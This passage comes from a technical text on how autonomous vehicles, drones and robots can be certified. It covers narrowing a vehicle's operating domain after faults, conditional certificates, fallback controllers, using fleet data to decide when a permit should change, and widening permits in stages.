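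If the fault occurs while the car is on the freeway at 100 km/h, the car is immediately outside its restricted domain, because it would need 124 metres to stop but can detect obstacles only 60 metres away. Slowing gently to 66 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes nearly 5 seconds and about 110 metres. During that time the car could hit a stationary object that it would normally have avoided. Braking harder would shorten this period but increase the risk of being hit from behind.

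The formula covers only stationary obstacles, and an oncoming car closes the gap much faster. The sensing range also varies by object, since a lidar can detect a truck from further away than a pedestrian in dark clothes. A cautious designer would use the range for the hardest object the car has to detect.

*Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (Mut, Sauter and colleagues, 2024), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes how a vehicle can adapt its domain when its brakes weaken. In the paper's example, the brakes can deliver 3 kilonewtons of force and the domain relies on no more than 2. If a fault lowers the available force to 2.3 kilonewtons, the domain can stay as it is. If the force falls to 1.5, the adapted domain relies on no more than 0.98, which keeps roughly the original margin of one third. The vehicle can adapt by lowering its top speed or leaving larger gaps. Mut and colleagues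 acknowledge that it may still have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the software can't find a suitable domain.

One rule lowers a car's top speed in proportion to the braking force it has lost, which is stricter than the physics requires. In the dry-road example with a range of 60 metres, halving the deceleration to 2 m/s² lowers the safe speed from 66 to 49 km/h, whereas the proportional rule would lower it to 33. The stricter rule makes stopping safer, but a very slow car can also be a hazard and may fail to finish its trip. A small simulation with impaired brakes tested top speeds of 5 and 2 metres per second. Neither run ended in a collision, but only one reached its goal.

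### Certificates with conditions attached

A car that recalculates its limits after each fault can end up with thousands of slightly different domains. A certifying body may prefer a short list that it can check in advance. Schneider and Trapp described a way to provide such a list in *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems* (2013). Their conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, contains several guarantees, ranked from best to worst. Each guarantee holds only while certain conditions are true, which the machine checks during operation.

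A condition is either a "demand", which another system must guarantee, or "runtime evidence", which the machine can establish for itself, such as a temperature reading. Each guarantee has a formula that combines its conditions using "and" and "or". The software evaluates the formulas and uses the best guarantee that currently holds.

*WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a hay baler that controls the tractor pulling it. The baler sets the tractor's speed and steering, and stops it to eject each bale. Farmers combine tractors and balers from different makers, and nobody can test every pair. One hazard is that the stationary tractor could start moving by itself. The protection against this must meet a stricter reliability grade near houses, where bystanders are more common, than in remote fields.

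The baler's certificate has three levels of guarantee. The highest level permits full automation everywhere and requires the stricter grade. The middle level permits full automation only in certain areas, which the machine could identify from its satellite position and a map. The lowest level is always available, but it permits neither automated steering nor starting from a standstill.

*Overture*, part of a handbook on these certificates from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, applies the method to a robot arm that shares a workbench with a person. Each speed setting has a worst-case stopping time, which depends on the arm's speed, load and height. A laser scanner checks that the space around the arm is empty, which guarantees a minimum time before anyone could reach the arm. The calculation assumes that people approach at 1.6 metres per second, so an extra 0.8 metres of empty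 space gives the arm another half-second to stop. When somebody comes closer, the guaranteed time falls and the arm has to use a slower setting. Some evidence still comes from people, such as a health and safety engineer, who must confirm that the settings are correct.

A robotaxi's certificate could have three levels of guarantee. The highest could cover freeways and require a sensing range of 135 metres, enough to stop from 65 mph on a dry road. The second could cover city streets at up to 50 km/h and require 40 metres, and the lowest could permit only pulling over. Officials could check three levels far more easily than a formula that adjusts the maximum speed continuously with sensing range, but the car would sometimes have to drive more slowly. With a range of 100 metres, it would be limited to 50 km/h, although the formula would allow 88.

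### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance can keep a machine safe without a detailed diagnosis of what has gone wrong. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine. It may perform very well, but nobody can prove that it is safe, as is often the case with neural networks. A second, much simpler controller can do little more than keep the machine safe, and engineers have verified that it does so. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the complex one can bring the machine into a state from which the simple one could not recover. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft from ASTM International, sets out this kind of arrangement.

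The decision module must switch controllers while the car still has room to stop. On a dry road, a car travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) needs 30 metres to stop. If the module checks the distance to an obstacle ten times a second, the car covers 1.2 metres between checks. The module must therefore switch as soon as it measures a gap of less than 31.2 metres, and slightly earlier if the complex controller could accelerate between checks. A larger margin is safer but takes control away from the complex controller more often than necessary.

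Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, designed a similar switch for an automated vehicle. When a system failure or another event violates the normal operating conditions, their supervisor switches from the usual planning software to a routine that stops the car in a safe position. They formally verified the design by proving mathematically that it has certain properties.

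Such a proof holds only if its assumptions are true, and one common assumption is that the measured distance to the obstacle is correct. The decision module, like a runtime monitor, therefore needs information independent of the main driving software. Engineers can give it its own basic obstacle detector, which uses lidar points to check whether anything solid is in the way without identifying it.

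There is still disagreement about how separate the fallback should be from the automated driving system. The international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, ISO 23793-1, assigns the manoeuvre to the automated driving system itself. The teleoperation paper proposes a dedicated system instead, and would let a vehicle drive only where that system could bring it to an adequate minimal risk condition. This seems a sensible test for any vehicle that might have to stop, though it could exclude many tunnels and narrow bridges.

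Nolte and colleagues argue that a vehicle needs both a restricted domain and a fast fallback. Changing route or driving style can take seconds, which is too slow for a critical error. But a fallback that can only stop the car is a poor response to a dirty sensor, particularly if the same weather makes many cars stop at once.

### Safety cases that the machine completes

When a machine changes its own settings, the safety case for the old settings may no longer apply. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues propose that the machine should complete its own assurance case, a safety case that can also cover other requirements, such as reliability. Before deployment, engineers write the parts about the software that makes the changes and leave placeholders for evidence about the settings it will choose. Whenever the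 machine selects new settings, it verifies them against the requirements and adds the results to the case.

The main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that surveys the ocean without contact with its operator. It must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. It can adjust its speed and switch individual sensors on or off. If several combinations meet both requirements, it chooses the one with the best balance of energy use and speed.

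Suppose the vehicle uses one sensor that takes 4 measurements a second, 90% of which are accurate enough. At 1.5 metres per second, that gives 24 good measurements for every 10 metres. If the sensor slows to 3 measurements a second, the figure falls to 18, which is too few. Slowing the vehicle to 1.35 metres per second raises it to 20, which is enough, if the accuracy stays the same. If the software finds no suitable combination within 2 seconds, the vehicle must stop and wait for the sensors to recover or for a person to send instructions.

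Waiting is usually a reasonable fallback for a survey vehicle in open water, but it would endanger a car on a freeway. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the requirements and the underlying vehicle are correct, so the machine can show that its new settings meet the 20-measurement rule but not that 20 measurements are enough.

### Approving the rule for narrowing

A certifying body can't review each of these changes, because the car has to respond within seconds. It approves the rule by which the car narrows its own domain. If *P* is the permitted domain and *h* is the vehicle's state of health, the rule can take this form:

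*R*(*h*) = *P* ∧ *C*(*h*)

*C*(*h*) stands for the extra conditions that apply in state of health *h*, such as "speed ≤ 66 km/h". Because these conditions are joined to the permit by "and", they can only narrow it. A mistake in *C*(*h*) might let the car drive too fast with a dirty lidar, but it can't allow it onto a road that the certifying body has prohibited. Officials should also require that a further fault never enlarges the domain, and a solver could search for cases where one does.

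The rule also covers recovery. Once a technician has cleaned the lidar, the car can use the freeway again without new approval, because the certifying body never withdrew its permission. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024) treats degradation and recovery as one process, in which the software weakens a requirement when conditions deteriorate and strengthens it when they improve. After an engine failure, for example, an underwater vehicle might aim for less than its usual 100 newtons of thrust. An approved rule would have to state which requirements the software may weaken. A car can reasonably arrive late, but it should still be able to stop within its sensing range.

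Officials therefore do most of their work before deployment. Schneider and colleagues expect safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies to issue a conditional certificate only after a "stringent manual check" of the safety argument. In DLR's scheme, Mut and colleagues have the developer determine what the system can do, while a third party controls the domain. For the robotaxi, officials would have to check which faults the health monitors can detect and how quickly, how each fault translates into a shorter range or weaker brakes, and what the car does when evidence is missing. They would also need to know where the figures for braking and reaction time come from, because an error in the rule would affect every car that uses it.

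### Faults that nobody listed

A rule based on a list of faults covers only the faults on the list. Faults can combine, just as operating conditions can, and 20 components that can each fail in one way already give 190 possible pairs of faults. Some faults also have causes outside the components, such as a film of road salt on a lens.

A better approach is to measure the ability directly. The car can record how far away it first detects landmarks whose positions it knows from a map, and it can compare its actual deceleration with the force it requested from the brakes. If it detects landmarks at shorter range or slows less than expected, it narrows its domain, whether the cause is salt, wear or a bad software update. Nolte and colleagues mention a proposal for occasional "self-characterization" manoeuvres, in which the vehicle tests its remaining capabilities. It might, for example, brake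 briefly on an empty road. These measurements can catch many faults that nobody listed in advance, but only those that affect a measured ability.

Fraunhofer IESE's software treats an unknown value as false, so a sensor that stops reporting can make the machine lose a guarantee but never gain one. This does not help when a sensor freezes and keeps sending its last good reading, because the software receives a normal-looking value and keeps the guarantee in place.

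Operating records can reveal limits that the designers missed. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) applies this to an automated parking system. The method collects cases in which the system became unsafe although every condition was within its limits. A decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of simple tests, then learns new limits from them. The unsafe cases have to happen first, although simulated ones are enough. A certifying body could let the software apply a learned limit automatically, provided the limit only narrows the domain.

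### When every component is healthy

Suppose a robotaxi approaches roadworks on a freeway at night. The lidar detects every cone, the cameras are clean and the brakes work. But the planning software treats the cones as the edge of an open lane and steers the car into the closed one. The sensing range is still 150 metres, so the stopping-distance formula still allows 111 km/h. No health monitor has found a fault, so the restricted domain is still the whole permitted domain. A conditional certificate would give the same result, because all its evidence about the sensors and brakes is true. The permit's written conditions don't help either, since "freeway, night, dry" describes the scene correctly. Dario and colleagues observe that such system-wide limits don't always match what the system's learned software can handle.

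Run-time assurance does better here, because the decision module reacts to danger whatever caused it. If a planning error sends the car into a closed lane where a truck is parked, the simple controller brakes for the truck. But if the lane ahead is empty, the car can continue towards the work crew at speed without triggering any intervention, and a trench may not register as an obstacle. Engineers could add a rule against entering closed lanes, but to enforce it the decision module would have to recognise a closed lane, which the car has just failed to do. A list of current roadworks from the highway authority would help, since it does not depend on the car's interpretation, though it would miss any closure the authority had not yet entered.

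*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* suggests that an autonomous system should itself determine whether changes have weakened its original verification, and alert its users if they have. The robotaxi in the closed lane has no sign that anything has changed, so it has no reason to alert anyone. A remote assistant, a passenger or a road worker may notice the mistake, but none of them can tell from one incident whether the car made a rare error or whether the whole fleet would do the same at the next set of cones.

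## Using fleet data to decide when a permission should change

When one robotaxi steers into a closed lane, nobody can tell from that trip alone whether the error was rare or whether every car in the fleet would have made it. Records from many cars can help answer this, and they can also show a slow rise in risk that no single trip would reveal. Before acting on these records, a certifying body has to decide which events to count, how many are too many, and how much driving is needed for the count to be meaningful.

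### Measurements attached to claims

UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, requires developers to keep checking the safety case against field data, using safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. The standard now uses this definition. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to repair the safety case.

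Suppose a robotaxi's safety case claims that the cars reliably detect the cones around roadworks. A safety performance indicator for this claim could measure the share of cones that the cars miss within 50 metres, with a threshold of 2%. The figure means little without the claim and the threshold, because a camera that misses 1% of objects may be good enough if the lidar catches them, but dangerous if nothing else does. Measures of comfort, such as how smoothly the car corners, are not safety performance indicators unless the safety case relies on them.

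An indicator also differs from a runtime monitor, which checks conditions in one car within seconds. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single such incident doesn't refute the safety case, so engineers have to look at the whole fleet's history to see whether it was the one expected incident or part of a trend.

An indicator that breaches its threshold counts against the safety claim it tracks, but *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a claim can be false while its indicator still looks fine. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 leaves it to whoever creates the safety case to define "safe", so a company could choose lenient thresholds. A certifying body would do well to agree the thresholds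 when it grants the permission, because after an incident everyone involved has a stake in where they are set.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries. Leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as hard braking or cars that get stuck. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, by the British transport research company TRL, similarly argues that regulators need more than a single measure based on traffic safety statistics.

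Recognition failures can reveal a bad software update sooner than wrong manoeuvres or injuries can, partly because the failures are more common. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 closed lanes per million miles. The driving software fails to recognise 1 in 100 of them, and a list of closures from the highway authority catches nine out of ten of those failures. The cars then enter one closed lane per million miles. If a bad update triples the software's failure rate, engineers can expect 60 recognition failures over the next 2 million miles instead of 20, an increase that is easy to detect. Over the same distance, entries into closed lanes would rise from about 2 to about 6, and injuries might not rise at all.

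Backups can also hide a problem. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics* (Koopman, 2020) gives the example of a car with two computers, so that one can take over if the other fails. If one computer fails every ten minutes, the car may still drive all day without trouble. But if the safety case assumed one failure a year, both computers will fail at the same time much sooner than expected.

The California DMV defines several of these events in its rules.

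| Event | What counts | When companies report it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 m/s, with deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Monthly during testing, and with a first application to deploy |
| Immobilised vehicle | A driverless car stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve or drive it | Monthly during driverless testing, quarterly after deployment |
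| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction prevents reliable driving | Monthly during testing with a driver, quarterly after deployment |
| Crash | Any crash that the federal reporting order covers | By the federal deadlines |

These reports cover less once a driverless taxi goes into service. The California DMV's deployment rules don't require routine reports of hard braking. The system-failure report counts takeovers by a person in the driver's seat, and a robotaxi has nobody in that seat. That leaves immobilised cars and police notices as the main routine warnings before a crash.

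Hard braking is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the car detected an obstacle late or that it responded well to a child running into the road. A robotaxi that drives smoothly into a closed lane and out again would not appear in the table.

### Comparing present risk with the approved baseline

A crossed threshold shows that some part of the safety case is wrong, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes a way to calculate the increase in risk. It addresses "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve service. Each change seems harmless because nothing bad happens at first, but the risk moves away from the level the regulator approved.

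The method starts with a model of how an accident could happen. The model lists the initiating events, the barriers that should stop each one from leading to harm, and the probability that each barrier works when needed. Test data supply the first estimates of these probabilities. Operating data then update them, and the model recalculates the probability of an accident. The risk ratio is this new probability divided by the approved one, so a ratio above 1 means that risk has increased.

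Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. One initiating event is hidden centreline markings, and one barrier is disengaging the neural network when its estimates go wrong. The barrier worked in 24 of 32 tests, so its estimated reliability is 75%. From this, they derive an indicator of no more than 2 failures in 10 taxi operations.

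Now suppose the operator lets the aircraft stray further before the barrier acts, to get aircraft off the runway faster. The barrier, judged by its original requirement, fails 4 times in 10 operations:

reliability = (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 71%

The estimated chance that the markings are hidden also rises, from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these changes raise the probability of running off the runway from 1.60 to 2.39 per 100,000 operations, a risk ratio of about 1.49. The usual risk matrix, which sorts risks into broad categories, puts both figures in the same "low" box. If the operator then relaxes the emergency braking as well, the probability reaches about 24 per 100,000, which is 15 times the baseline and breaks the safety target, even if no aircraft has ever left the runway.

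The numbers are invented, and one step seems to overstate the barrier's reliability. The calculation counts the six operations without a failure as successes for the barrier, yet it treats the markings as hidden only on the four occasions when the barrier failed. If the other six operations never needed the barrier, they are not evidence that it works. Its reliability would then be 24/36, or 67%, and the risk ratio would be higher. The equivalent mistake for a robotaxi would be to count miles without any cones as successes for the cone detector.

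Denney and Pai acknowledge other limits. Their software carries only the average of each estimate through the model, so the final figure comes without a margin of error. The example also covers only a slow taxi at dusk in poor visibility on a wet runway. A certifying body can still use the risk ratio to judge a change from the approved level without first settling the exact probability of a very rare accident.

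*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that responds faster to new evidence and applies it to detecting cones at roadworks. In the original tests, the detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7%. Ordinary updating reacts slowly with a record that long. Ten failed checks in a row would lower the estimate by less than half a percentage point.

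The method examines ten camera frames at a time and counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Frames without violations raise confidence in the safety claim gradually, while a violation lowers it at once. This makes the confidence score suitable as an early warning, but officials shouldn't read it as the probability of a crash.

The tests took place in a simulator, where the position of every cone was known. Nobody has that information on a real road, but Koopman suggests that a car with three kinds of sensor can record how often one of them disagrees with the other two. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) describes practical applications of such continuously updated safety cases as still scarce.

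### What a clean record proves

Operators often cite the miles their cars have driven without a serious incident. In its paper on highly automated vehicles, MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, calls this measure insufficient to prove safety. A short calculation shows that a clean record over a modest distance is weak evidence of safety.

If events occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is e^(−*λn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run of this length would have only a 5% chance:

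e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

For 25,000 clean miles, the minimum California requires before a company can widen a robotaxi permit, the upper bound on the event rate is 3/25,000 per mile, so the record shows only that events are rarer than about one in 8,300 miles. To show with the same confidence that they are rarer than one in a million miles, the fleet needs 3 million clean miles, or about 4.7 million miles if one event occurs.

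Estimating how often a bad system would produce the same record also helps. A fleet that enters a closed lane 5 times per million miles would complete 25,000 miles without entering one 88% of the time. A fleet five times safer would do so 98% of the time. A clean run of this length therefore barely distinguishes the two fleets.

### A running test

The zero-event bound suits a single decision after a fixed distance. After deployment, officials check the figures repeatedly, and each check is another chance to mistake bad luck for a real problem. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for this situation in the 1940s. It compares two explanations of the data, updates the comparison as new data arrive, and stops as soon as the data clearly favor one of them.

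Suppose the event is a driverless car entering a closed lane. The certifying body considers 1 event per million miles acceptable and 5 unacceptable. After *k* events in *m* million miles, the data are more likely under the unacceptable rate than under the acceptable one by a factor of

(5*ᵏ* e^(−5*m*)) / (1*ᵏ* e^(−*m*)) = 5*ᵏ* e^(−4*m*)

The score is the natural logarithm of this factor:

*S* = *k* ln 5 − 4*m*

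Each event adds ln 5, or 1.61, and each million miles subtracts 4. The stopping points depend on how often the officials are willing to be wrong. Here they accept a 5% chance of restricting a fleet whose rate is acceptable and a 10% chance of clearing one whose rate is unacceptable:

restrict if *S* ≥ ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89

accept if *S* ≤ ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25

The test continues while the score is between these values. Two events within the first 50,000 miles give a score of 3.22 − 0.20 = 3.02, which is enough for a restriction. With no events, the score reaches −2.25 after about 563,000 miles and the system passes. The table shows the mileage limits for other event counts, measured from the start of the test.

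| Events so far | Restrict if the latest came within | Accept if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 563,000 miles |
| 1 | Never | 965,000 miles |
| 2 | 82,000 miles | 1,368,000 miles |
| 3 | 484,000 miles | 1,770,000 miles |
| 4 | 887,000 miles | 2,172,000 miles |

With these settings, a single event can never trigger a restriction, however early it comes. That is reasonable when a car briefly enters an empty closed lane, but not when it drives into a work crew. The most serious events therefore need a separate rule under which officials investigate the first one.

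How long the test takes depends on the size of the fleet. A company with 1,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day covers 563,000 miles in under four days. One with 50 cars that each drive 100 miles a day needs almost four months. If a fleet has about 2.5 events per million miles, halfway between the rates defined as good and bad in the test, its score tends neither up nor down, so a decision can take much longer.

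If officials reduce the chance of missing a bad fleet from 10% to 1%, the clean distance needed for acceptance doubles to about 1.1 million miles. The threshold for a restriction rises only slightly, from 2.89 to 2.99.

Once the test has accepted a fleet, the score has to go back to zero for the next round. Otherwise, ten million clean miles would lower the score to −40, and it would then take 27 events in quick succession to trigger a restriction. But each new round brings another chance of restricting a good fleet by mistake. If that chance is 5% a round, a good fleet has up to a 64% chance of at least one false restriction in 20 rounds, which a large operator could complete within months. The officials should set the chance per round well below 5% for a large operator's fleet.

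### Seven cars at one site

The formula treats every event as independent, but cars in one fleet run the same software. If one car mishandles a new row of cones, the next may do the same, and several can fail at the same site, as seven Waymo cars did in May 2026. Counting those seven events separately adds 11.3 to the score, which would take 2.8 million clean miles to cancel, while counting them as one event adds 1.61, which is too little for a restriction.

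Seven failures at one site are weak evidence of how many other sites would cause the same failure, but they are good evidence of how often cars would fail at a site like this one, provided officials know how many cars passed through. If exactly seven cars arrived and all seven failed, the 95% lower bound on the chance of failure there is 0.05^(1/7), or 65%. If 200 cars arrived and seven failed, the observed failure rate is only 3.5%.

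The California DMV form for immobilised vehicles includes a question about whether several cars from the same company became stuck at the same time and blocked a lane within 50 metres of each other. Officials can use the answer to group related events, but the form has no question about how many cars got past.

The running test is the wrong tool for a failure that repeats this reliably. Officials need to know which features of the site caused the failure and where else those features occur, and they don't need an estimate of events per million miles before they bar the cars from similar roadworks. A group of stuck cars can also do more harm than the same number spread across a city, because together they can block a road that an ambulance needs.

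### Rare conditions and average rates

A fleet's average event rate can be acceptable even when its rate in one condition is dangerous. Suppose a fleet drives 0.5% of its miles through roadworks, with 50 events per million miles there and 0.75 elsewhere. Its overall rate is 0.25 + 0.75, or about 1 per million miles, which the certifying body accepts, but its rate in roadworks is ten times the unacceptable level.

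The solution is to test each condition separately, but this leaves too little data for each test. This fleet would have to drive about 113 million miles in total to collect 563,000 clean miles in roadworks. Counting encounters rather than miles helps, since a car that drives ten miles past a single closed lane has faced the problem only once. Simulation and staged tests can supply more encounters, if the software makes the same mistakes with simulated cones as with real ones.

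Limits set for separate operating conditions also have to keep the fleet within its overall limit. Denney and Pai suggest that an overall limit of one accident per million taxi operations becomes one per 100,000 in a condition that makes up a tenth of operations. If ten such conditions each had that limit, the fleet could have ten accidents per million operations without exceeding the limit for any condition.

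Officials need to know how many miles the fleet drove in each condition, as well as how many events occurred. In California, companies report the location of each immobilised car and the speed limit of the road, but the mileage rules require only each vehicle's total. Officials could therefore count the cars immobilised on freeways but not calculate the rate per freeway mile. Comparing that rate with the rate for human drivers is also difficult. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) noted that comparable human data for the same operating conditions are hard to find.

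### New software and old miles

An operator may replace the driving software several times a year, and after each update officials have to decide how much the old miles still count. Suppose a fleet drove 2 million miles without an event before an update and has driven another 100,000 without one since. If officials count all the miles, the zero-event bound is about one event per 700,000 miles. If they discard the old miles, it is one per 33,000. If they count each old mile as half a mile, it is one per 367,000. There is no formula for that weight because it depends on what the update changed. The old miles should count for more after an update to the passenger screen than after the installation of a new cone detector.

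Small operators might never pass if each new version meant discarding all data from earlier ones, though that rule would be simple. A fleet that drives 5,000 miles a day and gets a new version every six weeks covers 210,000 miles on each version, less than half of what the running test requires for a clean acceptance.

After a software update, good evidence should lose weight sooner than bad evidence. If every release cleared the record, an operator could erase two entries into closed lanes by changing a few lines of code. Officials could discount the old clean miles but keep the old events in the score until the operator shows that the new software handles the same sites correctly. Replaying the recorded sensor data through the new version would be a good first check.

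None of this is possible unless each event record includes the software version. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 requires companies to link indicator data to the configuration that produced it and to consider, as part of each software update, whether the indicators also need to change. The California DMV can ask for the version when it inquires about an incident, but its list of items for the routine immobilisation report doesn't include it.

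### Who counts the events

The operator supplies most of these figures and loses money if they lead to a restriction. It can improve them without falsifying anything, through small choices about what to count. Under California's definition, a stuck car is immobilised if someone has to retrieve or drive it. This seems to exclude a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then moves again on a remote assistant's advice. But the report form lists a remote assistant's command as one way to clear the lane, so two honest companies could count such a car differently.

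Fixed thresholds also encourage engineers to tune a car to stay below them. Limiting routine braking to 4.9 m/s², for example, would remove many hard-braking events from the reports and give some passengers a smoother ride, but the car would not detect obstacles any sooner.

Outside records can help show how complete an operator's report is. Suppose police and towing companies know of 20 immobilised robotaxis, and 15 of them appear in the report. This suggests that the report is about three-quarters complete, so if it lists 60 cars, the true number is about 80. It may be higher, since an operator is probably more likely to report cases the police already know about. In California, incorrect or misleading data can also be grounds for action against the permit.

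Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators to test whether the other indicators work. If people are getting hurt while every leading indicator stays within its threshold, the operator is measuring the wrong things. If new violations arrive before staff have analysed the last ones, the operator has lost track of the problem and should take precautions immediately. They also suggest checking whether the same violations continue after a restriction. If they do, the restriction was too weak, and the operator may have to ground the fleet. A certifying body could require the same check in its orders.

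### Carrying over earlier evidence

The running test starts each round from zero and ignores what officials already believe about the fleet, while Bayesian methods start from those beliefs and adjust them as data arrive. The score makes this adjustment easy, because officials only have to multiply their odds that the fleet is unacceptable by e*ˢ*.

After two events in 50,000 miles, this factor is 20.5. Officials who began by thinking rates of 1 and 5 equally likely should now be 95% sure that the rate is 5. If years of good data had instead made them 95% confident in the fleet, their starting odds of a problem would have been 1 to 19. Multiplying by 20.5 raises those odds to 20.5 to 19, a probability of 52%.

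This is fairer to a well-tested fleet, and a small operator doesn't have to prove everything again after each update. But the result depends heavily on the starting belief. If an operator persuades officials to start out 99.9% confident that there is no problem, the same two events raise the probability of a problem to only 2%. The starting belief should rest on evidence that still applies to the current software and roads, and should account for the clusters and missing reports.

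Conservative Bayesian inference tries to limit this dependence. Officials state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% sure the rate is below some value. The method then considers every starting belief that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result for the system. Denney and Pai say they have yet to explore this method. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists how to combine tests, proofs and operating data in one judgment among the open research challenges, along with certification over a system's lifetime.

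The decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on the probability of a problem. A needless restriction reduces the operator's revenue and inconveniences its passengers, while a missed problem can injure people. If officials consider a missed problem four times as bad as a needless restriction, they should restrict whenever the probability of a problem exceeds 1 in 5. By that standard, two closed-lane entries in 50,000 miles justify a restriction even for the fleet in which they were initially 95% confident.

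## Widening the permitted domain in stages

When an operator asks to widen its permission, its existing service records are of limited help. A robotaxi fleet may have driven two million miles safely on city streets, but it has no record on freeways because its permit has kept it off them. The operator must collect the missing evidence some other way, preferably starting where a failure would do little harm.

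Dynamic certification is a method for widening a system's permitted domain in stages, by repeatedly revising what the system may do and where. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) sets out the stages and a worked example. In their 2024 chapter, Bakirtzis and colleagues apply the method to AI systems with physical bodies, such as delivery robots.

### Pairs of use and context

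In dynamic certification, a permission is a set of pairs, each consisting of a use and a context. For a drone, delivering parcels in a suburb is one pair, and delivering them in a city centre is another. Inspecting roofs in the same suburb would be a third, because a drone that hovers beside a house for ten minutes creates different risks from one that flies past.

The certifying body first permits a few pairs of uses and contexts under strict conditions. It then gathers information about "nearby" pairs and adds those in which the system performs well enough. In an example from the 2024 chapter, a drone may at first fly only in rural areas by day, and later gains permission to fly in more densely populated areas or at night. The certifying body can also remove pairs if performance gets worse or a new risk appears.

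The chapter does not define "nearby". One sensible reading is that a nearby pair differs from an approved one in a single respect, which makes any failure easier to explain. Night flights over fields would then be one step from the drone's first permission, and night flights over a city would be two. The second step would need its own evidence because the combination of darkness and a city may be harder than either condition alone, as with rain and darkness for the robotaxi.

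### A model with four parts

Before testing starts, the designers write a base model of the system. It has four parts, which Bakirtzis and colleagues adapted from work by Kimmelman and London on how new medical treatments reach patients:

- Modules are the components of the system, mostly software, and the function of each. A drone might have one for navigation and one for its radio link.
- Contexts are the settings in which the system should work, such as a suburb.
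- Mappings define successful behaviour in each context. For example, a drone that loses its connection should land where it is.
- Variations are changes in the surroundings that the system should tolerate, such as a weaker signal.

Certification usually focuses on the contexts and mappings and treats the design as fixed. In dynamic certification, the designers can revise all four parts at any stage. If the drone keeps losing its connection in the city, they can remove the city from the list of contexts, or fit a better radio and try again.

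### Three stages of testing

Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or another tightly controlled setting. The designers check that the modules together produce the intended behaviour, and they build a model good enough for offline tests. They might discover, for instance, places where a drone gets stuck. Changes are cheapest at this stage, often because nobody has built the hardware yet.

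Transitional testing moves the system into the real world under close control, perhaps in a large industrial park with little public traffic. The testers want to find out where the system fails, so they put it in hard situations. They would learn more about the drone's limits from a few dozen attempted deliveries among concrete buildings, where the signal is poor, than from a thousand easy ones.

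During confirmatory testing, the system is in service with no controls beyond its permitted pairs. Staff monitor it closely at first and relax the monitoring as they learn how it behaves. They measure its reliability and look for cases where it works as designed but not as its users wanted. For example, the drone's software might count a parcel left on a wet lawn as delivered when the customer does not.

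A system can move between these stages in any direction. If the radio fails more often in supervised service than the designers assumed in their model, they go back, correct the model and repeat the affected tests. Meanwhile, the certifying body could remove the doubtful pairs and leave the others in force.

Dynamic certification still lacks rules for when to expand or restrict a permission. The 2024 chapter calls for clear thresholds but does not supply them. It also assumes that regulators or other independent experts can recognise good behaviour and enforce it. It warns that without better ways to measure uncertainty, dynamic certification could become a checklist that is no better than deploying a system and monitoring it.

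### How far the comparison with drugs goes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs in a similar way. It first allows a new drug for limited uses under careful oversight, then extends the approval as further studies and patient monitoring show that the drug is safe and effective. Bakirtzis and colleagues call this an "existence proof" that dynamic certification can work, but they also say, without explaining why, that the FDA's procedures cannot be used directly for autonomous systems.

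One likely reason is that a drug remains the same compound after approval, while a robotaxi's software keeps changing. Patients also respond to a drug more or less independently, whereas cars that share software can share its faults, so a trial with 1,000 cars may provide much less information than one with 1,000 patients. Unlike people who join a drug trial, pedestrians near a test vehicle have not agreed to the risk.

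Machines are in one respect easier to control than drugs, because they can be designed not to operate outside their permitted domain. American doctors can generally prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. California's 2026 deployment rules, contained in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, require companies to certify that their vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the stated operational design domain (ODD).

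### A drone that may land on a robot

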